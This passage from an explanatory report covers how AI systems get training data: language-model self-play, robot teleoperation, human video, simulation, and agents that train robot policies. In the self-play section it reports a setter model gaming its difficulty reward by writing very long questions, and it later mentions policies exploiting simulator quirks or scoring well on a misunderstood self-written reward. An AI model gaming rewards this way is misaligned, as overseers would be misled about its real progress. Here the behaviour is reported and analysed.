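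They checked these assumptions by having Claude Opus 4.8 compare the answers in each pair. In the first round, it preferred the solver's answer to the setter's 87.9% of the time, and this fell to about 66% later as the tasks got harder. It preferred the assembled answers only 21.1% of the time in the first round, so most of those labels were probably wrong. From the fourth round on, it preferred them more than half the time, and later between 70% and 80% of the time, once the solver had become better at the smaller parts.

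J-Zero improved through all ten rounds of training, while R-Zero peaked after two. With a 4-billion-parameter model, J-Zero raised the average score on open-ended tasks such as creative writing from 9.6 to 20.8, compared with 12.7 for R-Zero. On tasks with checkable answers, J-Zero raised the score from 44.9 to 54.4, compared with 49.6 for R-Zero.

Despite its name, J-Zero relies on an important source of human input. Its judge began as Skywork-Reward-V2, an existing reward model that had already learned from preference data. When Chu and colleagues kept this judge fixed, the model still reached 16.4 on open-ended tasks and 52.7 on checkable ones. It achieved about 60% of J-Zero's gain on open-ended tasks and more than 80% on checkable ones, so most of the improvement was possible with a judge that had learned nothing from self-play. The researchers also used scores on standard tests to decide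 when to stop training.

### Plateaus and a little human data

Language models often stop improving or get worse during self-play, so it is important to stop in time. Yu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity*, repeatedly trained two maths models on the models' own answers. By the third round, the smaller model's average score had risen from 37.1 to 40.3 and the larger model's from 45.3 to 50.6. Further rounds brought little improvement or made the models worse, probably because mistakes in the generated answers had accumulated.

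The setter's questions can also get worse. Training rewards a setter for repeating any type of question that earns high rewards, and R-Zero's penalty for repetition only partly prevents this. Yu, Liang and colleagues measured the variety of R-Zero's questions by counting distinct pairs of neighbouring words. Their measure fell from 35 to below 20 in the first 50 training steps. It then recovered, but only because the questions had become extremely long, and longer questions contain more distinct word pairs. The questions also became harder to answer, mainly because of their length. This is reward hacking, because the setter earned rewards for difficulty without asking questions that required deeper reasoning.

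Yu, Liang and colleagues found that a small amount of human data helped. Their method, R-Few, uses 1% to 5% of WebInstruct, a collection of 232,000 questions and answers from the web. Before writing a question, the setter sees up to five of these examples, chosen at random. The solver practises on both human and generated questions, but only those of medium difficulty. With this help, the variety and length of the questions stayed stable.

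The table gives average scores on nine tests of maths and general reasoning for two sizes of the base model Qwen3. It includes SPICE, in which the setter bases its questions on documents from a large collection, and General-Reasoner, a model trained on all of WebInstruct.

| Method | Human material added after pretraining | 4 billion parameters | 8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | None | 41.9 | 49.9 |
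| Absolute Zero | None | 46.9 | 52.8 |
| R-Zero | None | 48.2 | 53.7 |
| SPICE | A large collection of documents | 51.4 | 55.4 |
| R-Few, 1% | About 2,300 questions | 49.9 | 55.1 |
| R-Few, 5% | About 11,600 questions | 50.7 | 56.7 |
| General-Reasoner | 232,000 questions | 54.3 | 56.0 |

For the larger model, self-play with 5% of the questions did about as well as using all of them without self-play. For the smaller model, the full collection was still clearly better. SPICE's results suggest that the human material doesn't have to be questions, since ordinary documents also give the setter something new to ask about. The figures for SPICE and Absolute Zero come from a different paper, so small differences between rows may not mean much.

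The examples also influence what a model gets better at. When Yu, Liang and colleagues took all the examples from one subject, the model usually improved most in that subject, so developers can steer self-play by choosing the examples.

Even a strong model benefits from such examples when it writes problems. Yu, Mou and colleagues had several models write 1,000 questions each and estimated how many distinct kinds of question each set contained. Without examples, the most varied set, from DeepSeek-V4, scored 12.0. When the prompts drew on a pool of 175 example tasks, the score rose to 29.1, higher than the pool's own 20.0 because the model had combined and extended the examples.

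### Pretraining without human text

All of these language models were first pretrained on human text. Cowsik and colleagues removed this step too. Their generator writes programs in a tiny language built on eight single-character instructions, and their learner predicts each program's output one byte at a time. Every string of instructions runs without an error, so even a generator that starts out random produces programs the learner can learn from.

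The difficulty lies in deciding which programs deserve a reward. The researchers first considered rewarding output that was hard to predict, but nothing is harder to predict than random bytes, which teach the learner nothing. Their reward instead measures whether a program's output would push the learner further along the path it has been following:

$$r = \left|\langle g,\; P\,\Delta\theta \rangle\right|$$

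Here $g$ is the gradient of the learner's loss on the output, which indicates how changing each parameter would affect its predictions. $\Delta\theta$ is the change in the learner's parameters since the halfway point of training so far, and $P$ scales each parameter as the training algorithm does. Output that the learner already predicts well receives little reward because its gradient is close to zero. Random bytes also receive little reward, because their gradient is large but mostly unrelated to the direction in which the parameters have been moving.

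Within 512 rounds, the generator was writing programs that printed Fibonacci numbers and quadratic sequences. The researchers found neither in 164 million programs written at random. The learner also picked up new tasks, such as reversing a string or adding two numbers, from examples in its input without further training.

Cowsik and colleagues then tested the learner on real text, images, speech and DNA. Its loss fell predictably as they used more computing, $C$:

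$$L(C) = E + A\,C^{-b}$$

For text, $b$ was 0.123, so ten times as much computing removed about a quarter of the loss above the floor, $E$. Published values for ordinary training range from 0.048 to 0.099, so the same increase removes between 10% and 20%. These figures make self-play look better than it is, because its floor is higher. In one comparison of small models, the learner's loss on web text was 5.34 bits per byte, compared with 8 for random guessing and about one for large language models trained on text.

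The researchers explain the gap by distinguishing two kinds of information. Repetition, nesting and counting occur in many kinds of data, so a model can learn about them from invented programs. Facts about a particular world have to come from that world, so practice on generated programs could not teach a model who was president of the United States in 2006. For learning general structure, self-play worked better than training on artificial sentences from randomly generated grammars when the data was images, music or speech, but worse when it was text or code.

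The largest of these models had fewer than 25 million parameters, about 16,000 times fewer than Llama 3.1 405B, and Cowsik and colleagues do not propose the method as a replacement for natural data. It may work better as preparation for ordinary pretraining. A model that began with self-play needed 421 million tokens of image data to finish training, while one that started from random parameters needed 588 million. For audio, the figures were 320 million and 496 million. These savings exclude the computing used for self-play, and the two models' losses were much closer together by the end of training.

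## Teaching robots by remote control

Language models can generate their own practice problems partly because they begin with so much human text, and robots have no comparable starting point. The web has plenty of videos of people making coffee, but a video doesn't record the angle of each joint or how tightly the hand grips the pot, and a robot needs commands of that kind to move. Developers therefore rely heavily on teleoperation, in which a person controls the robot remotely, to record them.

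Nobody knows how many hours of recordings a general-purpose robot would need. Zhang (2026), in *Beijing-based humanoid robotics open-source dataset hits 20m global downloads*, cites an estimate by the brokerage GF Securities of at least 10 million hours, less than 5% of which exists. In *How filming your chores could train the android butlers of the future*, Yang quotes an executive at Micro1, a company that sells video of people doing chores, who put the figure at "probably billions of hours".

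### A session at the controls

*Learning Fine-Grained Bimanual Manipulation with Low-Cost Hardware* (Zhao, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) introduced ALOHA, a two-armed teleoperation system that cost less than $20,000. The operator moves two small "leader" arms by hand, and two larger "follower" arms copy the angle of every joint. To put a battery into a remote control, for example, the operator uses the right arm to pick up the battery and push it in, and the left arm to hold the remote control still against the spring.

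Fifty times a second, a computer saves:

- four camera images, from the front, from above and from each wrist
- the positions of the follower arms, as 14 numbers (six joints and a gripper for each arm)
- the positions of the leader arms, as another 14 numbers, which serve as the action to copy

The leader's positions are a better record of the action than the follower's because they contain some information about force. When the follower's gripper closes on a battery, it stops, but the operator can keep squeezing the leader's gripper. The follower's motors press harder as the gap between the two positions grows. The follower's positions alone would show where the gripper stopped but not how hard it was pressing.

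Each demonstration lasted 8 to 14 seconds and produced 400 to 700 rows of data. Most tasks took 50 demonstrations. Collecting 10 to 20 minutes of data took 30 to 60 minutes because the operator made mistakes and had to reset the scene after each demonstration.

Other systems use different controls. Operators at one Shanghai company wear virtual-reality headsets and exoskeletons, according to SiliconANGLE's *China is employing armies of human ‘cyber laborers’ to train humanoid robots* (2026). Stanford Engineering describes how researchers strapped themselves in behind the arms of Mobile ALOHA, a wheeled version of ALOHA. A headset or hand-held controller tracks only where the operator's hand is, so software must calculate the joint angles that put the robot's hand in the same place. Zhao and colleagues found that standard software often failed at this in the positions that delicate work requires.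 They also got better results on precise tasks with leader arms, whose weight steadies the operator's hands and keeps them from moving too fast.

### From recordings to a policy

A 12-second task at 50 steps a second gives a cloned policy 600 chances to make an error that compounds. Zhao and colleagues reduced that number with ACT (Action Chunking with Transformers), which predicts a chunk of $k$ actions at once:

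$$\pi_\theta(a_t, a_{t+1}, \ldots, a_{t+k-1} \mid s_t)$$

The input $s_t$ is the four current images and the 14 joint positions. The output is $k \times 14$ target positions. With $k = 100$, the output is 1,400 numbers that describe the next two seconds of movement. A 12-second task therefore needs six predictions instead of 600.

In simulation, the average success rate rose from 1% with single actions to 44% with chunks of 100. It fell slightly with longer chunks, probably because the robot then moved for too long without using new observations. Chunks also help when an operator pauses briefly halfway through a task. A policy that predicts one action at a time learns from the pause to keep a still arm still, so the arm may never move again. A chunk can include both the pause and the movement that follows.

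Switching abruptly from one chunk to the next makes the arm jerk. The full version of ACT therefore predicts a new chunk at every step and averages all its predictions for the current moment, with weights

$$w_i = e^{-m i}$$

where $i = 0$ is the oldest prediction. If $m$ is 0.01, the oldest of 100 predictions has a weight of 1 and the newest 0.37, so a new camera image changes the movement gradually.

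ACT learned each task from scratch in about five hours on one graphics card. Over 25 trials per task, it inserted the battery 96% of the time, put a shoe on a model foot 92% of the time and opened a small sauce cup 84% of the time. It threaded a velcro cable tie only 20% of the time, even with 100 demonstrations. The thin black tie was hard to see against the black table.

An ACT policy performs only one task and takes no instructions. To build a *vision-language-action model*, developers take a model already trained on images and text from the internet and train it on robot recordings to produce movements. *π0* (2024), from Physical Intelligence, adds a second network called an action expert, which starts with random numbers and refines them into a chunk of movements. π0's training data came from many types of robot. The later π0.5 has about 4.1 billion parameters, roughly 50 times as many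 as ACT. Developers can fine-tune it on demonstrations of a new task, and since October 2026 Physical Intelligence has let customers upload their own data to fine-tune its latest models.

### How many demonstrations a task needs

*From 12 to 200 Demonstrations* (Cowling, 2026) compared four policies on the single task of picking up a green felt ball and dropping it in a basket within 30 seconds, while ignoring two red balls. The robot was a hobbyist arm called the SO-101. *SO-101 Bench* (2026) lists the cost of its parts as $120 to $150, compared with about $4,900 for one ALOHA arm.

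All four policies received two camera images and six joint positions, and produced chunks of joint positions. SmolVLA and π0.5 also received a written instruction. ACT and Diffusion Policy learned the task from scratch, while SmolVLA, a small vision-language-action model, had been pretrained on recordings shared by hobbyists and researchers. One operator recorded all the demonstrations. They lasted 17 seconds on average, so even the largest set held less than an hour of data.

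| Policy | 12 demonstrations | 25 | 50 | 100 | 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACT | 3% | 28% | 45% | 93% | 88% |
| π0.5 | 40% | 70% | 68% | 75% | 73% |
| SmolVLA | 5% | 10% | 53% | 35% | 38% |
| Diffusion Policy | 0% | 30% | 50% | 20% | 40% |

ACT succeeded in 1 of 40 attempts when trained on 12 demonstrations, and in 37 of 40 when trained on 100. With 12, it usually closed its gripper in the wrong place. With 25 or 50, it often reached the ball but then lost it, and with 100 it rarely made either mistake. Pretraining gave π0.5 a large head start, but it kept fumbling the ball no matter how many demonstrations it had. How Cowling fine-tuned π0.5 mattered even more than the number of demonstrations. Adjusting 17% of its parameters led to 130 successes in 200 attempts, while adjusting 0.07% led to 4 in 110.

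The lead ACT took at 100 demonstrations is less certain than π0.5's early lead. Each figure for these two policies comes from 40 attempts, so the margin of error is about 15 percentage points either way. Cowling also tested them on different days in different light. Every policy trained for a fixed number of steps, so a model with 200 demonstrations trained on each image about one-seventeenth as often as one with 12, and π0.5 may have levelled off because it had too little training.

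One task with one arm and one operator can't establish how many demonstrations robots need in general. In *HiFi-UMI* (2026), π0.5 succeeded 37.5% of the time after training on 400 demonstrations recorded with hand-held grippers, and needed 3,200 to reach 85%. Cowling's ten test layouts were also within the area the demonstrations covered. Cowling cites earlier research by Lin and colleagues, who found that for robots that must work in unfamiliar places, adding new surroundings and objects helped more than adding demonstrations in the same ones.

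### Data factories

*Real2Sem2Real* (2026) reports that an operator took about 48 seconds to give one demonstration of a simple task, including resetting the scene. At that rate, a hundred demonstrations would take 80 minutes. Collecting demonstrations becomes expensive when this is repeated for thousands of tasks, in many settings and with many robots.

China has built an industry to teach robots by remote control. Zhang's article in the Global Times reports that more than 70 robot training grounds were operating there by the end of June 2026, with another 46 planned or under construction. One, run by the Beijing Innovation Center of Humanoid Robotics, has more than 150 robots in mock homes, shops, factories and medical settings, and has delivered nearly 30,000 hours of data to customers. The centre also publishes RoboMIND, a free dataset of more than 300,000 recordings of two-armed robots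 doing over 700 tasks. An analyst told Yang that most of the humanoid robots mass-produced in China so far had gone to training and research.

American companies do similar work on a smaller scale or send it abroad. At Tutor Intelligence, operators in Boston, Mexico and the Philippines control 100 robot arms in Watertown, Massachusetts, according to the Miami Herald's *Silicon Valley's humanoid robots are learning how to do your job*. Encord, a San Francisco start-up, has built a furnished home and a data-centre server rack in Hayward, California, for its operators to practise with.

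One of those operators, Fernando Flores, can spend eight hours a day making a robot pour a cup of coffee. He checks for spills, tips the coffee back into the pot by hand and starts again, hundreds of times. "The repetitiveness, it can cause some discomfort," he said. He disagreed that the job requires no thought, since he has to devise new versions of the task by moving the mug and changing what is on the counter. In China, the work has attracted people from other low-paid jobs. *Ordinary Folk in China Are Helping to Train Robots* (Hu, 2026) describes one data collector who used to deliver food.

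### What 10,000 hours would cost

Published prices vary widely, partly because they cover different things. Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *PyRUA-DataFarm*, obtained a quote of about 800 yuan ($117) an hour for a full service in China. They had no comparable quote for North America, so they used Claude Opus 5.5 to estimate the labour cost there. The estimate was about $290 per usable hour of data, excluding the robots and the building. It was based on the assumptions that operators earn $40 an hour, a quarter of recordings are unusable, and supervision and checking add 45% to the operator's cost. Encord charges up to $1,000 an hour.

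| Basis | Price per hour of data | 10,000 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Full-service quote, China | $117 | $1.2 million |
| Labour only, North America | $290 (range $190 to $520) | $2.9 million ($1.9 to $5.2 million) |
| Encord's highest price | $1,000 | $10 million |

Zhang and colleagues had a reason to find teleoperation expensive, since they were proposing a cheaper replacement, but records of operators' time also show that it is slow. For *Zetta-RSR* (2026), two people took four days, or 64 person-hours, to record 24 hours of demonstrations. In *Synthesizing Dexterous Robot Demonstrations from Human Videos via Virtual Try-On* (2026), teleoperation required two people and produced about 14 minutes of data per person-hour. At these rates, 10,000 hours of data would take about 27,000 to 43,000 person-hours, or 7 to 11 weeks for 100 people working full time.

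The 10 million hours in GF Securities' estimate would cost between $1.2 billion and $2.9 billion at the two lower prices. A large company or a government could afford that, but the money might not buy a robot that works everywhere. Alan Fern, a robotics professor at Oregon State University, told Rest of World that the plan to solve robotics with enough teleoperation and video data is "not a super-crazy idea" but "very unproven".

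### What the recordings leave out

A policy trained in one room may depend on how that room looks. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned π0.5 on 100 teleoperated demonstrations for each of five tasks, including folding a towel and putting a block in a drawer. In the original scene, the robot succeeded in 84 of 100 trials. With a new tablecloth and coloured lights, it succeeded in 46.

One remedy is to take the robot to more places, but this is even slower. Rest of World describes a Beijing man who paid 149 yuan ($22) for a three-hour visit from a humanoid robot that was collecting data. The robot spent an hour folding about three pieces of clothing, while a human housekeeper who came with it did most of the chores.

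The recordings also contain little information about touch. As Potter notes, operators often cannot feel what the robot is holding, so they must judge its grip by eye. This makes them clumsy at the delicate work where demonstrations would be most useful. ALOHA's leader arms capture some of the force an operator intends, but its cameras and joint sensors don't measure the pressure on an object or show when it starts to slip. Some newer centres plan to record pressure, including one in Fujian that China Daily (2026) describes.

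Operators delete many recordings of their mistakes. Flores deletes the recording when he spills coffee, because Encord's customers generally want clean examples. The Beijing centre says that more than 95% of its data meets its standard, while Zhang and colleagues assume in their estimate that only 75% is usable. Discarding failures raises the cost of the remaining data and can remove the examples of recovering from mistakes that a cloned policy needs.

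The recordings that remain include the operators' habits. In Cowling's demonstrations, the operator typically paused for 2.8 seconds before moving. Diffusion Policy predicted only 1.6 seconds at a time, so the correct prediction for the opening images was often to stay still. It never started moving in 106 of 110 attempts. After Cowling cut the pauses, it failed to start in only 15 of 150. The success rates in the table are for the version trained on these trimmed demonstrations. SmolVLA, trained on the untrimmed recordings, froze in 94 of 200 attempts. ACT and π0.5 were trained on the same pauses but never froze. ACT may have avoided freezing because it predicted longer chunks of movement, but π0.5's chunks were about as short as Diffusion Policy's.

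Even careful operators vary their movements, which makes them harder to copy. Zhao and colleagues trained ACT to pass a cube between two simulated arms, and it succeeded 86% of the time when it learned from a program's demonstrations but 50% when it learned from a person's. The person passed the cube in a slightly different place each time. Operators may also move slowly to be precise, as they did in *Learning Bimanual Manipulation via Action Chunking and Inter-Arm Coordination with Transformers* (2025), and a policy that copies them will be slow too.

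Finally, a demonstration is specific to the type of robot used to record it. The joint angles that bring one arm to a cup would send an arm with longer segments past it, and recordings from a two-fingered gripper don't show how to use five fingers. A company that redesigns its robot may therefore get less use from its old recordings. Training on many kinds of robot can reduce this problem. Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (2026) describes a model that folded laundry with a robot for which it had no laundry-folding data, by recombining skills learned elsewhere.

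## Training robots with fewer demonstrations, or none

Teleoperation is slow and expensive, so developers are looking for ways to collect training data without a robot, an operator or both. They can record people doing chores with their own hands, or let the robot learn from its own attempts, on real hardware or in a simulator. In 2026, general-purpose AI models also began to set up this trial-and-error training, with nobody demonstrating the task.

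### Recording people instead of robots

Recording a person wiping a table requires a camera but no robot. Hoque, Huang and colleagues (2025) used Apple's Vision Pro headset to create *EgoDex*, a dataset containing 829 hours of people handling objects. The headset films what the wearer sees and tracks the wearer's hands and fingers in three dimensions.

Newer collections are more than a hundred times as large. *Egocentric-100K* has 100,405 hours of manual labour, about seven hours from each of some 14,000 workers. In November 2026, the chip company NVIDIA released 100,000 hours from Human-1M, which pairs first-person video with head and hand tracking and written descriptions. According to *NVIDIA opens 100,000 hours of human motion data* (O'Shei, 2026), NVIDIA has not released the other 900,000 hours. The released part is more than three times what the Beijing training ground, with its 150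 robots, had delivered to customers.

A robot cannot copy a hand directly, because its joints are in different places. Developers therefore convert the movements, a step called *retargeting*. Software finds the person's wrist and fingertips in each frame, then searches for joint angles that bring the robot's hand to matching positions. A typical version solves

$$q_t = \arg\min_q \; \sum_i \big\| f_i(q) - \alpha\, p_{i,t} \big\|^2 + \lambda\, \big\| q - q_{t-1} \big\|^2$$

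Here $p_{i,t}$ is the position of the person's wrist or fingertip $i$ at time $t$, and $f_i(q)$ is the position of the matching part of the robot when its joints are at angles $q$. The number $\alpha$ allows for the difference in size, and the last term discourages sudden jumps from one frame to the next. For a two-fingered gripper, the thumb and index finger can stand for the two jaws, and the other three fingers are ignored.

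Retargeting recovers positions but not forces. A video of someone picking up an egg shows where the fingers stopped but not how hard they pressed, so it lacks even the limited information about intended force that ALOHA's leader arms record.

The images are also a problem, because the training video shows human hands and the robot will see its own. EgoHumanoid-V2, a method for transferring skills from people to humanoid robots, adds a drawn robot arm to the images of the human demonstrator. It also corrects the retargeted movements in two steps, first for the shape of the robot's body and then for how it accelerates and balances. According to the French news site Le Fil Robotique, in *Vers un modèle généraliste de locomanipulation humanoïde* (2026), policies trained on this data without any robot demonstrations of the four real tasks tested did about as well on them as policies trained by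 teleoperation.

Another approach postpones the conversion. A model compresses the change between two successive video frames into a short code called a *latent action*, which works like a motor command that isn't tied to a particular body. The Decoder reports that NVIDIA used latent actions to train DreamDojo, a model that predicts what a robot's camera will see next, on 44,000 hours of human video. A second stage of training on one particular robot then taught the model what that robot's commands do.

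Hand-held grippers avoid much of this trouble. The person uses a gripper like the robot's with a camera attached, so the recorded movements and view are close to the robot's own. The start-up Generalist uses wearable devices that it calls "data hands". According to The Rundown Robotics, it pretrained its GEN-1 model entirely on recordings from them and used robot hardware only in a final hour of training for each task. Generalist reports 99% reliability on jobs such as folding boxes and packing phones. For the later GEN-1.5, IoT Tech News reports a 66.5% success rate on a new task after a single training step on one minute of data. An hour of practice on a task still appears to make a robot much more reliable than a minute of data on a new one.

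NVIDIA has published similar results for GR00T 2, which it trained on robot data as well as the 100,000 hours of human recordings. *Practice Makes Precise* (Docca, 2026) reports an average success rate of 71% across 50 tasks after one demonstration of each, and 95% after five. Without any demonstration of the task, the model completed 40 of the 50 at least once. This is a weak standard, since a robot that succeeds once in twenty attempts would meet it.

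Walking while using both hands is harder to learn from ordinary first-person video, which rarely shows the camera wearer's legs. To train λ0, a policy for humanoid robots, researchers therefore recorded 500 hours of whole-body activity from people wearing a light motion-capture system. Training started with varied first-person recordings, then used the 500 hours to teach the policy to coordinate the body with the hands, and finally adapted it to a specific robot and task. Le Fil Robotique reports that λ0 was tested on one benchmark and four real tasks, too few to show how well it would work in an ordinary home.

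All these methods reduce the robot operator's work, in some cases to minutes per task, but the 14,000 workers in *Egocentric-100K* are demonstrators too.

### Practice on a real robot

A robot that practises can learn from its own successes and failures, and needs people mainly to correct it and to judge the results. In 2024, Jianlan Luo and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, demonstrated how quickly this can work with a method called HIL-SERL (human-in-the-loop sample-efficient robotic reinforcement learning). It teaches one task at a time:

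1. A person steers the robot through examples of success and failure, and a small image classifier learns to tell them apart. Its verdict becomes the reward.
2. The person records about 20 or 30 demonstrations.
3. The robot practises while the person watches, ready to take over with a hand controller whenever it gets stuck.
4. The learning algorithm trains on all of this data together, and the person intervenes less and less.

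Luo and colleagues taught robots to plug a memory card into a circuit board, fit a timing belt and whip a block out of a Jenga tower. Most tasks took 1 to 2.5 hours of practice, and the belt took about 6. The finished policies succeeded in essentially all 100 trials of each task. Policies trained by imitation on a comparable amount of human data succeeded about half the time and completed the tasks more slowly.

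DAgger also collects corrections, but its policy only copies them. HIL-SERL rewards its policy for finishing a task, and more for finishing sooner, so the policy can become faster than the person who corrected it. However, each policy did only one job on one bench, and a person had to supervise the training throughout. That might be acceptable in a factory that fits the same belt all day, but a household robot would need new supervised training for every chore.

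In late 2025, Physical Intelligence applied practice to a large general model, π\*0.6, which runs the espresso-making robot. Its tasks last minutes, so knowing only whether an attempt succeeded gives little information about which movements helped. The company therefore trained a second network to estimate, from the camera images, how long the robot still needs to finish. Suppose the estimate drops from 60 seconds to 50 in two seconds. It has fallen by eight seconds more than the time that passed, so the movement gets the label "positive". If the cup slips and the estimate jumps to 80, the label is "negative". The policy trains on both kinds of movement with their labels attached, and in use it is always prompted for a positive one.

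People remained heavily involved. For assembling cardboard boxes, each round of practice combined about 600 unassisted attempts with 360 in which an expert could step in. After training, success rates were above 90% on most of the tasks. In runs much longer than a normal laboratory test, the company's robot made espresso for 13 hours and folded unfamiliar laundry in a new home for more than two hours. These runs are among the best evidence that a learned policy can keep working outside the room where it trained, though they came after extensive human demonstrations and covered a handful of chores.

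### Reinforcement learning in simulation

With a simulator, nobody has to stand beside the robot while it trains. According to Understanding AI, the humanoid company Figure built a digital copy of its Figure 02 robot and had it try to walk millions of times, with a program scoring every attempt. Simulated falls do no damage, and thousands of simulated robots can practise at once. In 2021, Nikita Rudin and colleagues at ETH Zurich and NVIDIA trained a four-legged robot to walk on flat ground in under four minutes, using a single graphics processor.

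A policy that works in a simulator may fail on a real robot, because no simulator has the friction, weights and delays exactly right. The standard remedy, *domain randomisation*, is to train in many slightly different simulators at once. Before each attempt, a program draws new values for the uncertain quantities, written together as $\xi$, and the policy learns to do well on average:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim p(\xi)} \left[ \, \mathbb{E}\left[ \textstyle\sum_t r(s_t, a_t) \,\middle|\, \xi \right] \right]$$

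If engineers don't know how slippery a floor will be, they might vary its simulated friction coefficient from 0.3 to 1.2, the motors' strength by 10% and the delay before each command by a few hundredths of a second. A policy that can walk under all these simulated conditions has a good chance of walking in the real world. Humans choose the ranges $p(\xi)$. Ranges that are too narrow may exclude the real conditions, while ranges that are too wide produce a robot that shuffles even on floors with good grip.

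Engineers can also model the robot's own body inaccurately. Menlo, a company that trains humanoids to walk, argues in its documentation that a perfect digital twin is unnecessary, provided the policy receives data of the same type, timing and quality in the simulator as on the robot. Otherwise the policy learns to exploit quirks of the simulator, which is a form of reward hacking that relies on faulty physics instead of a faulty test.

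### Why walking came before handling objects

Walking transferred to real robots first partly because its reward is easy to write. A common form compares the robot's velocity $v$ with the one its operator requested, $v^*$, and subtracts a small penalty for the effort $\tau$ of the motors:

$$r = e^{-\|v - v^*\|^2 / 0.25} - c\,\|\tau\|^2$$

Before any penalty for effort, a robot told to walk at one metre a second receives a reward of 0.02 for standing still, 0.37 for moving at half speed and 1 for full speed, so every small improvement raises its reward. Rewarding a robot only for plugging in a cable gives it no such gradual signal. A robot that waves a plug about at random may never hit the socket, so engineers must either reward intermediate steps, such as approaching, aligning and pushing, or supply demonstrations. Each added reward gives the policy another way to collect points without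 finishing the task, for instance by hovering near the socket.

Walking also tolerates errors in simulated physics better than handling objects does. A walking robot touches the ground with its feet, the ground is usually firm, and the next step can correct a poor one. Fingers touch an object at several points that slide, stick and let go, and a small error in simulated friction can decide whether a screw turns or drops. A plug that is a millimetre off jams. Soft things are harder still, since a cable or a shirt can bend into countless shapes. A robot can also walk without cameras. By 2020, researchers at ETH Zurich had a four-legged robot crossing mud and snow using only its sense of its own joints and motion. To pick something up, a robot generally has to see it, so the differences between rendered and real images also become a problem.

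In 2019, OpenAI showed that handling skills learned in simulation could transfer to a real robotic hand. The hand learned to turn the faces of a Rubik's Cube from the equivalent of about 13,000 years of simulated practice, in which conditions varied randomly over ranges that widened automatically as it improved. A conventional program worked out which faces to turn. On the hardest scrambles, the hand finished only 20% of the time.

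The gap has narrowed since. NVIDIA's Newton, a physics engine, can model cloth, cables and how a strawberry deforms in a robot's grip. According to Docca, the company MicroAGI uses simulated practice to improve GR00T 2 at swapping Ethernet cables. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) trained its MolmoBot models to handle objects using only simulated data. Ai2 notes that most similar projects still begin with real demonstrations, and that manipulation needs more precise physics than its earlier work on navigation. It says the models transferred successfully to real robots because the training varied the scenes, objects, lighting, physics and tasks, extending domain randomisation to the whole room.

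*Real-to-sim-to-real* (World Labs, 2026) describes rebuilding a real task as an interactive simulation, then varying the clutter, lighting and object positions to produce thousands of versions. The company says robots trained this way have worked for hours with "zero real-world training data". This means no recordings of robots doing the task, since the system first reconstructs the real scene.

People still choose what the robot should learn, and they usually choose the reward and the ranges of variation too. Some of the other work is already automatic. For example, MicroAGI uses AI agents to create and calibrate its simulations.

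### Language models that control robots

General AI models are now taking over more of that work. The simplest arrangement gives a language model direct control of the robot. Isola (2026), in *Robot-Use Agents*, compares the model to a puppeteer and says researchers long thought this impractical because language models were too slow and had a poor grasp of space and of physical cause and effect. In a test called CaP-X earlier in 2026, twelve leading models wrote programs to control robots. The Decoder reported that none matched the reliability of human-written programs in a single attempt, and that even the best failed unless people had supplied ready-made building blocks.

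By October, those building blocks were no longer essential. *OpenRUA* (2026) gave a coding agent access to a robot's standard software, the documentation and a few basic tools. The agent's instructions were to find out what the robot could do and keep working until the task was physically done. The agent reads camera images as files, writes a short program to move the arm, looks at the result and revises the program.

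Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) tested the same ability on a simulated Unitree G1 humanoid with ten household and industrial tasks. Each model practised every task five times and could keep only the notes and code it had written. It was then tested on ten new scenes per task, with different rooms, lighting and details. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 episodes without being shown how to do the tasks, though in a simulator where nothing wears out or breaks.

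Speed is the main obstacle. In RoboColiseum, another simulated test, each task in one instruction-following set took a language model an average of 32.5 minutes, according to the Chinese technology site Xinzhiyuan. Four leading models beat specialised robot policies at following instructions and understanding space, but all four lost to a specialised policy at movements such as pouring and opening doors. One model recognised a cooking pot but gripped it awkwardly, then lifted it properly after a hint about the handles.

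### Models that train the robot's policy

A slow model can still be useful if it does its reasoning before the robot acts. In the ACE-CaP-0 project, Claude Opus 5.5 helped develop programs for a two-armed robot, which then ran them without the model (EconoTimes, *Claude Opus 5.5 Robot Programs Succeed in 221 of 240 Trials*, 2026). In PyRUA-REAL, agents practise on a real robot and save the programs that work for reuse (Le Fil Robotique, *PyRUA-REAL*, 2026). DexAgent starts from one first-person video of a person doing the task. According to Zhidongxi, its agent rebuilds the objects in a simulator, works out how they interact (for example, a bottle cap must turn before it lifts), and generates varied robot movements to train a policy. The figures for OpenRUA come from Le Fil Robotique.

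| System | Human demonstration of the task | Where it was tested | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenRUA, with Claude Opus 5 | None | Two simulated benchmarks | 99.0% and 87.0% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | None | Simulated humanoid, ten tasks in new rooms | 61% |
| ACE-CaP-0 | Not stated | Real two-armed robot, eight tasks | 92.1% |
| PyRUA-REAL | Not stated | Real robot, eight tasks | 91.1% |
| DexAgent | One video | Real robot, 11 tasks | 63.6% |

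*Cléo* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) goes furthest in handing robot development over to an agent. The paper calls Cléo a "robot-dev agent", as opposed to one that only uses a robot. Given a task, Cléo builds a simulated environment, generates data in it and trains a policy, repeating this cycle until the policy is ready for a real robot. The robot then runs the fast policy on its own. Cléo uses no task-specific human demonstrations, and its tasks include reacting to sudden changes, precise handling and coordinating several arms. The abstract, published on 4 December 2026, calls the policies "fast, agile, reactive, precise, and forceful" but gives no success rates, so it is better evidence of the range of tasks Cléo attempts than of its reliability.

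Training without task-specific demonstrations still relies on human work. An agent that can write a simulator has learned from large amounts of human text and code, some of it about robots, and people wrote the physics engine it runs. Letting the agent write its own reward adds a new risk, because the same model may misunderstand the task in both the reward and the simulation, and the policy will then score well at the wrong task. O'Shei (2026), in *Agentic simulation shifts the robotics data bottleneck*, makes a related objection to research by Kaiyuan Chen, Shuangyu Xie and colleagues, whose coding agents set up simulations and write rewards without demonstrations. He argues that a policy trained this way fits the simulator's assumptions instead of the friction and sensor noise of a real machine, so someone still has to test it on hardware.

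Testing robots on real tasks takes people even when there are no demonstrations, because someone usually has to reset the scene after a mistake, such as when the robot knocks a cup off the table. *Scaling Online Exploration for Robot Agents* (2026) describes six real tasks in which Claude Code received a typed instruction and the robot's tools, but no demonstrations, object models or trained policy. The agent could send requests to a human operator, who could answer by chat, and the researchers recorded every time the operator reset the scene or intervened.

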